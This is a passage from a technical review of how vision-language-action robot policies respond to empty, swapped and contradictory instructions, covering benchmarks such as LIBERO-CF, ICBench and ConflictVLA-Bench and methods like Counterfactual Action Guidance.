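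The sentence also interfered with normal instructions. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 75.5% to 1.0%, Evo-1's from 92.0% to 80.0% and Fast-WAM's from 95.5% to 82.0%, while π0.5's did not change. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better. But nothing in the policies' training would have taught them to obey this kind of condition.

They also tried adding examples of waiting to the training data. They fine-tuned a GR00T N1.7 model on 200 demonstrations from the Goal suite. Each time the model processed a training example, the software had a 15% chance of replacing the instruction with an empty string, one of eight neutral sentences or random letters, and changing the correct action to holding still. The researchers trained three versions with different random seeds and compared them with the GR00T checkpoint in the table above, which had the same training without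 the replacements.

This initially appeared to solve the problem. Over 1,800 trials with an empty string, "do something" or "xxx", the three versions never completed a task, whereas the comparison model did so in 60.5–63.0% of trials. Each version touched nothing in at least 98% of trials with each input. The versions also touched and completed almost nothing when given neutral sentences that were not in the training data, such as "the coffee is hot". They still followed normal instructions as well as the comparison model did.

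They were less reliable at keeping the arm in place. Depending on the null input, the non-start rate was 87.5–100% for the first version, 1–57% for the second and 25–81% for the third. The arm drifted slowly, in small movements that added up over 300 steps. Part of the difference between versions comes from the 5 cm cut-off, because the typical drift was about 3 cm in the first version and roughly 4 to 8 cm in the other two. For someone standing next to the robot, a 6 cm drift is very different from an unrequested attempt to move a wine bottle.

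The policies failed more seriously when the researchers gave instructions that named missing objects, such as "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen with no refrigerator. All three versions started moving in every trial and completed one of the available tasks in 66–70% of trials. The comparison model did so in 63.5%. Training had taught the policies to recognise text that does not look like a task, but not to check whether a task was possible in the scene.

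A developer could also block all movement whenever the instruction is empty, without training the model further. Jang and colleagues calculated from their existing trials that this would have prevented all 188 of the tasks that π0.5 completed with an empty instruction, but none of the 180 it completed after "do something" or the 173 after "xxx".

### How much an unfamiliar input can reveal

The main objection to null tests is that the policies were usually not trained on null instructions. In the training data for Jang and colleagues' comparison model, every instruction described a task and came with a demonstration of it. A policy's response to an empty string may therefore be weak evidence of how it uses a real instruction.

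This objection matters less if the aim is to test whether a robot is safe to leave switched on. Speech recognition can miss a command or pick up part of a nearby conversation, so a robot may well receive null instructions in use. But the objection is serious if the aim is to measure instruction dependence, particularly when a policy fails the designated task.

Grant and colleagues ran SmolVLA's LIBERO checkpoint 500 times on the Object suite with an empty instruction, and it never succeeded, although the scene alone is enough to identify the task. In a smaller check, it succeeded on 11 of 12 trials with the true instruction and on none with an empty, one-token or irrelevant prompt. But a different SmolVLA checkpoint, trained on the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded on 82% of easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. The LIBERO checkpoint might depend on the name of the object or only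 on receiving text that resembles its training instructions, and a null test gives the same result in both cases.

Grant and colleagues examined what π0.5 loses internally when filler replaces its instruction. With the filler made of function words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 trials on the Goal suite. They then added a fixed pattern to its internal activity at the positions of the instruction. The pattern came from the average difference between the activity under the true instruction and under the filler. π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 trials with this pattern, compared with six with a random pattern of the same size.

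The policy therefore kept its ability to carry out the task under the filler and mainly lacked information about the goal. This weakens the objection for π0.5 but does not remove it, because the added pattern also makes the internal activity more like that under a familiar instruction. The pattern could be correcting for the strangeness of the input as well as supplying a goal. The same method, with one pattern for all positions, did not work on SmolVLA.

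The objection is weaker when a policy completes a task under a null instruction. π0.5 does so in 94% of trials, moving an object to a sensible place, so the missing instruction has clearly not disrupted its movements. It has a strong default in this kitchen, but that does not mean that it ignores real instructions. The same checkpoint does the designated task in 96% of trials when it receives an instruction. Both GR00T checkpoints also follow the instruction for another task in the kitchen in more than 90% of trials.

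Developers could answer the objection by including null instructions in training, but this changes the policy they want to measure. Fang and colleagues trained a version of π0.5 with the instruction randomly removed from some examples. They then asked it for objects that had appeared only in the background during training, using a procedure that amplifies the instruction's effect. It touched the requested object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary π0.5 under the same procedure. Removing instructions during training apparently made the policy rely more on the scene.

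By contrast, the policies that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned stopped completing tasks under null instructions, but still turned to available tasks when someone asked for a missing object. A policy can therefore learn to pass a null-instruction test and still fall back on its default tasks in other cases.

A null test can also make a scene habit look weaker than it is. Fang and colleagues found that removing the instruction lowers π0.5's success rate on the Object suite from 98.2% to 56.6%, which suggests that the instruction strongly influences what it does. But when Jiang and colleagues asked π0.5 for a different object in those scenes, it still went for the original one on most trials.

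## Giving a different instruction in the same scene

A counterfactual test changes the instruction but keeps the scene the same, for example by telling the robot to fetch the ketchup instead of the salad dressing. Unlike a null test, it has a correct outcome, and a robot that acts out of a habit triggered by the scene produces a different outcome. The instruction is also an ordinary sentence, often one used in training, so unfamiliar input is less likely to explain a failure.

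The new task must involve an object that is in view and within reach, and it should differ from both the designated task and the policy's default task. In LIBERO's Goal kitchen, π0.5 usually puts the bowl on the plate when it has no instruction, so it would seem to obey a request to do that even if the request had no effect.

Researchers who study question answering about images used the same idea earlier, though they changed the image, whereas the robot test keeps the image and changes the words. Models could often answer from the wording alone. For example, the answer to questions that began "Do you see a" was usually yes. In 2017, Goyal, Khot and colleagues, in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, paired each question with two similar images that called for different answers, so a model that ignored the image could get at most one of the two right. In 2020, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues extended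 the idea to ten language datasets with what they called contrast sets. Experts made small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer, and models scored markedly lower on the edited versions.

### LIBERO-CF

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues built for this test, has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only in the background during training.
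- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the designated one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) asks for longer tasks that involve new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in the LIBERO demonstrations, so its scenes cannot be exactly those of training.

The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches an object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot finishes a task. Each rate has a faithful score, for the task in the new instruction, and a biased score, for the designated task, which nobody has asked for. The table gives the grounding rates, with the requested object first and the designated object second. The two can add up to more than 100% because a robot may touch both objects in one trial.

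| Model | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% / 84.7% | 2.0% / 99.6% | 4.0% / 62.9% | 6.0% / 87.3% | 4.7% / 83.6% |
| π0 | 70.9% / 37.1% | 6.0% / 59.4% | 20.4% / 83.1% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 28.8% / 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% / 61.3% | 11.4% / 68.8% | 51.6% / 58.4% | 20.7% / 74.0% | 30.8% / 65.6% |

Success rates are even more lopsided. π0.5 finished the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the designated task in 60.9%, while OpenVLA-OFT finished them in 0.4% and 78.6%.

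π0 does better than π0.5 on CF-Spatial, although it is the older model and scores lower on standard LIBERO. It was also the model that lost most when Fang and colleagues removed the instruction altogether. Both results would make sense if π0 leans more on the words in these scenes.

To see how much the designated object attracts the robot, they removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. The three models' average grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and their average success rate from 20.0% to 40.0%. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. In many of its earlier failures, then, π0.5 could do the requested task but went for the designated object instead. But OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of trials even without the designated object there, so that object's presence explains only part of its failure.

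### The same test where only the instruction identifies the task

Instruction swaps in the Goal kitchen give almost the opposite result from LIBERO-CF, which alone might suggest that these models barely use language. In the Goal kitchen swaps, the new instruction always comes from one of the suite's other nine tasks.

Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of 450 trials, and so did π0.5 in a smaller experiment. OpenVLA-OFT's rate fell to 74% when they reduced the instruction to its content words, and to 67% when they dropped words at random. The policy therefore relies on much of the instruction's wording.

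Jang and colleagues obtained similar results with two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints, which completed the requested task in 92.0% and 96.0% of 200 trials and the designated one in 0.5% and 0.0%. They also ruled out that the robot would have done the requested task anyway by giving it an empty instruction from the same starting positions. The two checkpoints then completed that task in only 3.0% and 5.0% of trials. From 180 of the starting positions, the first checkpoint completed the requested task under only one of the two instructions, and in 179 of those cases it was the real request.

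Xie and Alanwar then ran the swaps on the Object suite, where the layout identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task in 0 to 1% of trials and the designated task in 97 to 100%. π0.5 did the requested task in 28%, the designated task in 30% and neither in 42%.

### Why π0.5's results vary so much

Other experiments on the Object suite's scenes produced different figures for π0.5. Jiang and colleagues found that it completed the requested task 11.5% of the time and the designated task 69.5% of the time. On CF-Object, the rates were 5.8% and 66.8%.

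*Seeing Is Not Reaching* recorded where six VLAs first closed their grippers after an instruction swap in five Object scenes. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the designated object in every trial, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0.5 went to the designated object in only 36 of 200 trials and to the requested object in two. In 157 trials it went to the place where the requested object had stood in its own training scene, although something else was there now. π0 did the same in 197 trials, and its variant π0-FAST in 191.

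The new instruction clearly changed what these three models did, but it made them move to a memorized location. This could explain many of the trials in which Xie and Alanwar saw π0.5 complete neither task.

The tendency to go where the requested object stood in training could also account for part of the disagreement between experiments. Each of the ten targets in the Object suite stood in one of two places during training, so many pairs of targets shared a place. If the designated object now stands in the requested object's old place, a robot that goes there from memory picks up the designated object, and the experimenter records a scene habit. If the two places differ, the same tendency counts as doing neither task. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used swaps that separate the two places. Sorting the other experiments' trials by whether the places differ would show how much this matters. Differences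 between checkpoints and in the choice of requested objects may also contribute.

### What decides whether a policy switches

The first influence is how well the scene alone predicts the task. Xie and Alanwar tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites. It followed 98% of swapped instructions in the Goal kitchen and 0% in the Object scenes, so the policy cannot simply be insensitive to language.

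The training recipe matters too. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both learned from demonstrations in which the Object scenes identify the task, but they respond very differently when the instruction is swapped in those scenes. The coloured-square experiment also showed that a policy may not learn a cue available in its data. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT differ in their earlier training, their architecture and the way they produce movements, among other things, so no one can yet say which difference explains their responses.

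A third influence is whether the policy ever trained on the requested task in that scene. In the Goal kitchen it always had, because every swapped instruction came from the same ten it was trained on. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new requests for LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal scenes, checked in the simulator that each was possible, and ran π0.5 20 times on each. It succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% of trials on the new ones.

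| What the new request changes | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of two identical bowls to pick up | 5 | 11.0% |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

Nine of these requests were for the Goal kitchen, and π0.5 succeeded on 30.0% of those trials, compared with 97.0% for the ten tasks it had trained on there. A high score for swaps in that kitchen therefore shows that a policy can choose among tasks it has trained on, but not that it can follow any reasonable request.

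*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions in the Goal kitchen still influenced what the policy did, but they tended to select another behaviour from the demonstrations, even when that behaviour did not satisfy the request.

Familiarity with a task from another scene may help in some cases. In the Spatial scenes, π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials and the bottom drawer in none. Opening the middle drawer is one of the Goal tasks, but it was not demonstrated in the Spatial scenes.

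The total failure on new destinations is harder to explain. Eight of the 13 tasks were in the Spatial scenes and required the robot to put something on the stove or the cabinet instead of the plate. The Goal suite teaches both movements with a bowl, but π0.5 failed in all 160 trials in the Spatial scenes. π0.5 does distinguish between several destinations for the same bowl in the Goal tasks, so Hou and Zhao's conclusion that it almost completely ignores descriptions of the destination is too broad. It may fail in the Spatial scenes because the new tasks begin just like the designated one, with the robot picking up the bowl, after which the image looks like the middle of a very familiar demonstration.

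### Adding the missing demonstrations

If a policy fails because it never trained on a request in that scene, training it on demonstrations of that request should help. Hou and Zhao fine-tuned π0.5 on 56 demonstrations of one new task, and its success rate on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. They acknowledge that this could be memorisation. The result does confirm that the model could learn the movement.

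Training on several new tasks at once worked much less well. With five new Spatial tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When training also included the rest of LIBERO's original tasks, success on the new ones was only 4%. With 16 new tasks and none of the originals, success fell from 26.2% to 6.2%.

They take this as evidence of a fundamental limit on how VLAs understand language. But a policy that fails 94% of trials on tasks from its own training data has a general problem with learning. The cause may be the scripted demonstrations or the fine-tuning, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The Goal suite itself shows that these models can learn many instructions in one scene.

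Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations given to π0.5 on a real robot arm, in scenes that each allowed three tasks. They gave the model 20 demonstrations of one task and zero, one or two of each of the others. They then tested four of these rarer tasks ten times each, including picking up the left or right of three identical cups and putting a cup in a basket. π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the rarer tasks, 8 of 40 with one of each, and 22 of 40 with two.

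Training coverage and the information in the scene are hard to separate, because a scene no longer fully identifies the task once it has demonstrations of a second one. With 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others, the entropy H(ℓ | o) is 0.53 bits instead of 0, and with two each it is 0.82 bits. The extra demonstrations both taught the robot new movements in that scene and made the instruction necessary for telling the tasks apart. We cannot tell from the experiment which effect produced the improvement.

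### Swaps on real robots

A simulator might exaggerate the problem, because each LIBERO scene is so uniform. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated their swaps with real objects in six scenes. π0.5 moved toward the requested object in 10.8% of trials and toward the original target in 80.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 4.2% and 94.2%. These results are close to those from the simulated Object scenes, as one would expect if the policies had learned the same kind of habit from both sets of scenes.

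π0.5 did better in Fang and colleagues' main tests on a real arm, in which it had usually seen one demonstration of each rarer task. Its performance depended on what distinguished the objects. When the instruction was to "Pick up the cup on the right" or its counterpart for the left, and three identical white cups stood in a row, it touched the correct cup in only 20 to 30% of ten trials each. With identical cans of corn, it chose the one on a plate in 60% of trials and the one in a bowl in 40%.

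π0.5 also picked up a Rubik's Cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, although its fine-tuning data included no demonstrations of either. In four of the five failures with the cube, it went for the scene's usual object. Its earlier training had evidently given it some ability to recognise and grasp new things, but the scene habit often prevented it from using that ability. The samples are small, so a single trial changes each rate by ten percentage points.

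### Ignoring a request or failing to carry it out

A low success rate in a counterfactual test can mean that the robot went for the wrong object, or that it went for the right one and dropped it. LangGap can't distinguish these because it reports only whether the robot succeeded, while LIBERO-CF also reports whether it touched the requested object. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials but finished the task in only 34.4%, so poor execution accounted for a large share of its failures. OpenVLA-OFT rarely touched the requested object and usually completed the designated task instead, so its failures came from choosing the wrong target rather than from poor execution.

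Another approach is to help the robot with one part of the task. In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a conventional controller that received the exact position of the requested object and moved the open gripper above it before the VLA took over. With this help, π0.5 lifted the requested object in 91.5% of trials with changed tasks, compared with 40.0% on its own. When the controller also carried the object to its destination, overall success reached 77.7%.

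So π0.5 could nearly always grasp the object once its gripper was in the right place. But a gripper just above the ketchup is a strong visual cue to pick up the ketchup, and the controller had already chosen the object, which the instruction was supposed to do. The result therefore doesn't show that π0.5 would have followed the instruction with a little more help.

Zheng and colleagues also measured whether a new instruction changes which object the robot chooses. They compared pairs of trials in the same scene, one with a new request and one with an empty instruction. Their Same-Lift Rate is the share of pairs in which the robot lifts the same object first. A high rate means that, even after a clear request, the robot usually chooses the object it would have chosen without one. This measure combines the null and counterfactual tests, and the experimenter does not need to know the policy's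 default task beforehand.

OpenVLA-OFT had a Same-Lift Rate of 96.0% over 50 pairs on the Object suite. The policy lifted the designated object in 90.0% of trials with an empty instruction and in 94.0% with a new request, and it never lifted the object that the new request named. The Same-Lift Rate was 90.0% for π0.5 on the Long suite and 86.0% for π0 on a simulated two-armed robot.

The Same-Lift Rate needs to be read alongside the separate counts for each set of trials, because a high rate can arise by chance. If a robot lifts the designated object in 90% of one set of trials and 94% of another, unrelated set, it will lift that object in both trials of about 85% of pairs, since 0.90 × 0.94 ≈ 0.85. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a robot that responds to every new request by lifting some third object has a rate of zero but follows instructions no better than one that always lifts the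 salad dressing.

### A request that the model encodes but does not obey

When a robot goes for the wrong object, the model may have lost the request, or the request may still be represented inside it without controlling the movement. Jiang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They gave an instruction for each of six objects in ten simulated scenes, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the requested object from the models' internal activity at the positions of the instruction's words. The probe was almost perfectly accurate, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on robot demonstrations.

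This is easy to achieve, because those positions receive the object's name as input. The probe rules out the explanation that the model discards the name, but it doesn't show that the model connected the name with the object on the table. In one example, Jiang and colleagues changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. They measured attention, which indicates the parts of the image the model draws on when it processes a word, and found that attention from the new name stayed on the tomato sauce. The robot picked up the tomato sauce both times.

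They also checked whether the new request affected the movement as the model computed it. At each layer, they converted the internal activity into a provisional movement and compared it with the one for the original instruction. Naming another visible object changed this movement more than naming an absent one, and an unrelated sentence changed it most. The request therefore had some influence on the calculation, but the comparison measures only how far the movement shifted, not whether it shifted towards the requested object.

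Fine-tuning seems to have reorganised how the models represent instructions. Before it, π0.5's activity was similar for requests for the same object, even in different scenes. Afterwards, activity in the middle layers was similar within a scene, regardless of the object requested. Jiang and colleagues also broke the activity down into 12 components. After fine-tuning, all of them varied more with the scene and less with the requested object, in every layer they analysed from the second onwards. This fits the robots' behaviour well, though Jiang and colleagues note that it does not establish a cause.

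Many VLAs have a vision-language part, which processes the images and instruction, and a separate action part, which generates the movement. Grant and colleagues altered SmolVLA's internal activity by inserting activity from other runs into each part. Changes to the action part sent the arm to the wrong locations, while changes to the vision-language part made the arm stall. They conclude that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action part supplies the coordinates.

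*Seeing Is Not Reaching* cites an experiment from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that replaced π0.5's encoding of the instruction and scene with the encoding from another task. The arm then went to the other task's object. The action part can evidently direct the arm to a different target when it receives a different encoding, so the failure to switch targets may arise largely in how the vision-language part combines the instruction with the scene.

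### Counterfactual Action Guidance

If a new request shifts the movement in the right direction but not far enough, it may help to exaggerate the shift. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance, which runs at test time and leaves the trained policy unchanged. It computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and combines them:

a = a_scene + ω · (a_full − a_scene)

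Here a_full is the movement the policy proposes from the scene and the instruction, a_scene is the movement proposed from the scene alone, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1, the formula returns the policy's ordinary movement.

Suppose the scene alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the right, towards the salad dressing. When asked for the ketchup, which is on the left, the policy outputs a movement of 6 cm to the right. The instruction has shifted the movement 4 cm to the left, but the gripper would still go the wrong way. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 gives a movement of 4 cm to the right, and ω = 3 gives 2 cm to the left. Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, on which language has less influence. Larger values made the robots' movements inaccurate.

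The scene-only movement can come from the same policy with its instruction removed, which requires no training, or from a second model trained on images alone. The table shows the averages for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| Method | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the designated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance from the same policy | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
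| Guidance from a second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With the second model, the guidance reduced completions of the designated task by 24.7 percentage points but raised completions of the requested task by only 8.5. The robot often stopped completing the wrong task without completing the requested one instead. For someone who asked for the ketchup, the guidance therefore helps less than the grounding rate suggests, although a robot that fails may be preferable to one that completes a different task.

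OpenVLA-OFT gained little. Even with the second model, it touched the requested object in 11.3% of trials and completed the requested task in 2.1%. The method can only amplify a difference that the instruction already makes, and for this policy the instruction often makes hardly any difference.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* repeated the π0.5 experiment on three of the four suites with a stricter measure, whether the gripper first closes on the requested object. The rate rose from 17.7% to 24.7% with guidance from the same policy and to 30.7% with guidance from a second model. Another laboratory has therefore reproduced the improvement. But guidance from the same policy lowered π0.5's success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%, a considerable loss for a robot that mostly receives familiar requests. The method also increases the time to compute each batch of movements from 80 to about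 130 milliseconds, and using a second model nearly doubles the memory required.

On the real arm, guidance from a second model raised the grounding rate by 9.4 percentage points and success by 17.2 points on average, without harming the well-practised tasks. Guidance also helped when extra demonstrations were added. On the four rarer tasks, π0.5 succeeded on 8 of 40 trials with guidance and 3 without it when it had no demonstrations of them. With one demonstration of each task, it succeeded on 20 trials with guidance and 8 without, and with two, on 30 and 22. Without demonstrations, all eight guided successes came from one task, putting the cup on the plate. The robot failed every trial of the other three with or without guidance, which fits Fang and colleagues' caution that the method cannot supply a skill the policy lacks.

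## Instructions the scene contradicts or makes impossible

A contradictory test gives an agent an instruction that it cannot carry out as worded, and checks whether it does the scene's usual task anyway. In LIBERO's Goal kitchen, an instruction can go wrong in four ways:

- **Absent object:** "open the refrigerator door", when there is no refrigerator.
- **False property or position:** "pick up the white bowl" when the only bowl is black, or "take the bowl off the stove" when the stove is empty.
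- **Impossible action:** "eat the cream cheese".
- **Self-contradiction:** "put the bowl on the plate and leave the bowl where it is".

A model can detect a self-contradiction from the sentence alone. It has to compare the sentence with the image to notice an absent object or a false property, and it has to know what its arm can do to recognise an impossible action. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which classifies the instructions a robot should decline, instead groups self-contradictions with impossible actions, because in both cases the robot can understand the request but cannot carry it out. It also includes ambiguous requests, such as "pick up the bowl" when there are two.

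### ICBench and linguistic blindness

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark, ICBench, from the 30 tasks in LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites. They left each scene unchanged and altered a word or two of the instruction. They gave a false colour to the object ("white bowl"), the destination ("black plate") or both, or changed the preposition, as in "put the wine bottle under the cabinet". They ran 50 trials of each altered task and counted how often the robot completed the original task.

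Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three suites with four kinds of altered instruction. In 31 of the 36 combinations, the robot completed the original task in at least 90% of trials. The lowest rate was 76.4%, for π0 in the Goal kitchen with a changed preposition. They use the term "linguistic blindness" for this tendency to let what the robot sees override what the instruction means. They measure it with a Linguistic Grounding Score, which is the success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate with the altered one. A score near zero is supposed to identify a policy that is insensitive to language.

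The Goal suite results show why that reading is too strong. Xie and Alanwar gave unreadable instructions to an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites. The table lists their results next to OpenVLA-OFT's average over the four ICBench alterations. The two studies may have used different checkpoints.

| Suite | Unreadable instruction | Contradictory instruction | Normal instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
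| Object | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Spatial | 82–86% | 96% | 98% |
| Goal | 10% | 96% | 98% |

A policy that ignored its instruction would complete the designated task in about 10% of Goal trials. OpenVLA-OFT completed it in 96%, so it must have chosen the task from the words the researchers had left unchanged, such as "wine bottle" and "cabinet", while missing the word "under". Its grounding score in this suite was between −0.4 and 7.8 points, even though its success there depended almost entirely on the instruction. The policy seems to match each instruction to the closest one it knows from training, which is a serious weakness but a different one from ignoring language.

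In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT's results do fit a policy that ignores its instruction, since it succeeds just as often with gibberish. The results for π0.5 are less clear. It completed 88–96% of trials there with ICBench's contradictory instructions, but Xie and Alanwar found that unreadable ones lowered its success to 62–72%, so the words ICBench left unaltered apparently still helped.

Some of the alterations also create only weak contradictions. If someone asks for the bowl to be put on "the black plate" and the only plate on the table is another colour, many people would use that plate.

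Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the models more sensitive to the altered words without retraining. Some tokens in a model's input receive a large share of its attention regardless of their meaning. The method moves part of that attention from such tokens in the instruction to the other words. In the Goal suite, the average rate at which the models completed the original task despite contradictory instructions fell from 85% to 42% for π0 and from 96% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT, but only from 93% to 90% for π0.5. Average success with normal instructions changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

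On a real arm running π0, the method stopped the robot from putting a blue cube in a drawer when the instruction contradicted the scene. The robot hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. The researchers interpret this as the policy detecting the inconsistency, but the method might also make the policy fail whenever a sentence differs from those in training. Testing rewordings that keep the instructions' meaning would distinguish the two explanations.

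### ConflictVLA-Bench

A robot can fail the original task while still attempting it, for example by reaching for the bowl as usual but missing. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore compares how the robot moves as well as whether it succeeds. It tests eight VLAs on 1,413 conflicting instructions written for LIBERO scenes, running each instruction from five starting states. It pairs every trial with one in which the same model receives the valid instruction from the same starting state.

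All eight models completed the original task less often when the instruction contradicted the scene or itself. π0.5's completion rate fell least, from 94.5% to 77.2%, and OpenVLA's fell most, from 78.7% to 22.5%. The next table shows the average across the eight models for each kind of conflict.

| Kind of conflict | Original task completed, valid instruction | Original task completed, conflicting instruction |
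|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 90.5% | 69.9% |
| Absent object | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| False position or relation | 89.7% | 51.0% |
| Impossible action | 91.6% | 46.6% |

π0.5 almost never reacted to a self-contradiction, completing the original task in 93.8% of those trials. This is the one kind of conflict that a model could detect without looking at the scene.

In the last two rows, every object named in the instructions is present, so the altered words can send the arm to a different real object or place. This could explain the larger drops without the models noticing these conflicts more often. The movement measurements fit this explanation. For these two kinds of instruction, the gripper's approach to the original target was about 80% of its approach in the paired valid trial, compared with 92–94% for the other two kinds. But movements were only 11–13% weaker for all four kinds, so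 the robots were hardly stopping.

Hou and colleagues then looked only at pairs in which the model succeeded with the valid instruction and failed with the conflicting one. In those failures, the gripper still made 59–74% of its usual approach to the original target, depending on the model, and its movements were only 13–37% weaker. They call this pattern Failed Persistence. OpenVLA's gripper made 69% of the usual approach in its failed trials, so the model's low completion rate doesn't show that it was being cautious. Individual trials varied widely, and Hou and colleagues caution that not every failure fits the pattern.

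They also report that the gripper's path over the first 20 actions stayed 65–85% similar to its path in the valid trial. This is weaker evidence than it looks. By their formula, 65% similarity means the two paths were about 4 cm apart on average. Both trials begin at the same point, so even movements towards different objects would start out close together. Comparing two valid tasks from the same start would show how much similarity to expect by default.

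Prompting the models to check the instruction first did not reliably help. When π0-FAST was prompted to hold back if it found a conflict, it completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often under conflict, but its success on valid instructions also fell by 38.8 points. OpenVLA's rates fell by 5.4 and 20.2 points, respectively. No model's movement changed in the intended direction on every measure.

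### Acting on an impossible request

Jang and colleagues wrote six impossible requests for the Goal kitchen, including "eat the cream cheese", "paint the cabinet red" and "throw the bowl at the wall". They gave these requests to two GR00T N1.7 checkpoints, in 200 trials each. Neither checkpoint held still in any trial. The checkpoint they had fine-tuned completed one of the kitchen's ten tasks in 61.0% of trials, and NVIDIA's official version did so in 73.0%.

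The first figure is close to that checkpoint's rate of about 63% with either an empty instruction or a request for an absent object. The official version completed a task in only 43.5% of trials with an empty instruction, so an impossible request made it more likely to complete one. The words may have pushed it towards a task it had learned, but the researchers leave open how it chose.

These are the two checkpoints that nearly always obeyed feasible swaps in the same kitchen, so they do not ignore language. The instruction determined which task they did, but not whether they started.

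Both can be true because the demonstrations include no examples of declining, which is also why these policies don't wait when they have no instruction. Unlike a computer-use agent faced with conflicting requests, such a policy usually can't reply in words either, so it must do something with its arm even when someone tells it to eat the cream cheese.

A contradictory test therefore measures both whether a robot responds to the words and whether it can decline a request, so failing to stop is, on its own, poor evidence that the robot ignored its instruction. A feasible swap in the same scene helps separate the two abilities. The GR00T checkpoints pass the swap in the Goal kitchen, so the ability they lack there is declining. OpenVLA-OFT fails the swap in the Object scenes, so a scene habit is enough to explain why it also carries on when the instruction is contradictory.

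### What the robot should do instead

Researchers disagree about what a robot should do when the scene contradicts its instruction or makes it impossible, and the robot's score depends on which response they count as correct. ICBench counts any failure to complete the original task as correct. Jang and colleagues accept only a non-start, in which the arm stays almost still. A robot that hovers over a bowl without completing the task would therefore pass on ICBench but fail under Jang and colleagues' criterion.

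Stopping at once can also be wrong. *VLN-NF* (2026) gives navigating robots instructions to find an object that is not in the named room. One camera image cannot show that the object is missing, so the robot has to explore the room before reporting that. Similarly, someone who asks a tabletop robot for an absent cup might want it to look behind a cereal box first.

In other cases the nearest sensible action is best. A person who asks for the white bowl when the only bowl is black may have misremembered the colour. A robot that hands over the black bowl fails every test described so far, though the person may be satisfied. Making the same kind of guess with two medicine bottles would be dangerous. A test therefore has to specify the correct response to each request, including whether the robot may ask a question.

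### Training robots to reject false premises

Developers can add the missing examples of declining. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) did this with LLARVA, a VLA that can produce text as well as movements. They used nine tasks from the RLBench simulation benchmark and replaced the object in many instructions. When the new object came from another task, the model learned to suggest a correction, such as "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?" When the request was absurd, such as opening "the top elephant", it learned to say it could not find the object and end the exchange.

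The resulting model, IVA, detected all the plausible false requests and 95.6% of the absurd ones, averaged over the nine tasks. The ordinary LLARVA, which had not been trained to detect false requests, detected none.

IVA still followed valid instructions about as well as LLARVA, succeeding on 42.7% of valid trials compared with 38.7%. The uncertainty on each figure is more than eight percentage points, so a small drop in performance can't be ruled out. Success at sweeping dirt into a dustpan rose from 60% to 88%, while success at putting money in a safe fell from 40% to 28%. With only 25 trials per task and both models failing most valid requests, it is hard to tell whether learning to refuse did any harm.

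The near-perfect detection may also overstate what IVA learned. Each scene belonged to one task, and the false instructions in the test came from the same procedure as those in training. The model could have learned that "jar" is the right word in the jar scene and rejected every other noun without searching the image. Its suggestion of the jar would then be a verbal habit triggered by the scene. To rule this out, someone would have to request a second object that is visible in the scene but was never the target in training. A model that checks the scene should accept that request.

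In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of defects, with more than 14,000 instructions involving absent objects, false colours and shapes, impossible movements, unsafe requests and nonsense. In their system, a multimodal language model first decides whether to act on the instruction or reject it. If it acts, it passes an encoded goal to a separate movement policy. If it rejects the instruction, the arm stops.

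The test gave one defective instruction followed by up to five valid ones, which shows how acting on a bad request can prevent later ones from being carried out. RoboFlamingo, a comparison model, had also been trained to output no action for defective instructions, but when asked for an absent orange block, it picked up the red block and put it in a cabinet. It then couldn't follow the next instruction, which was to lift the red block from the table.

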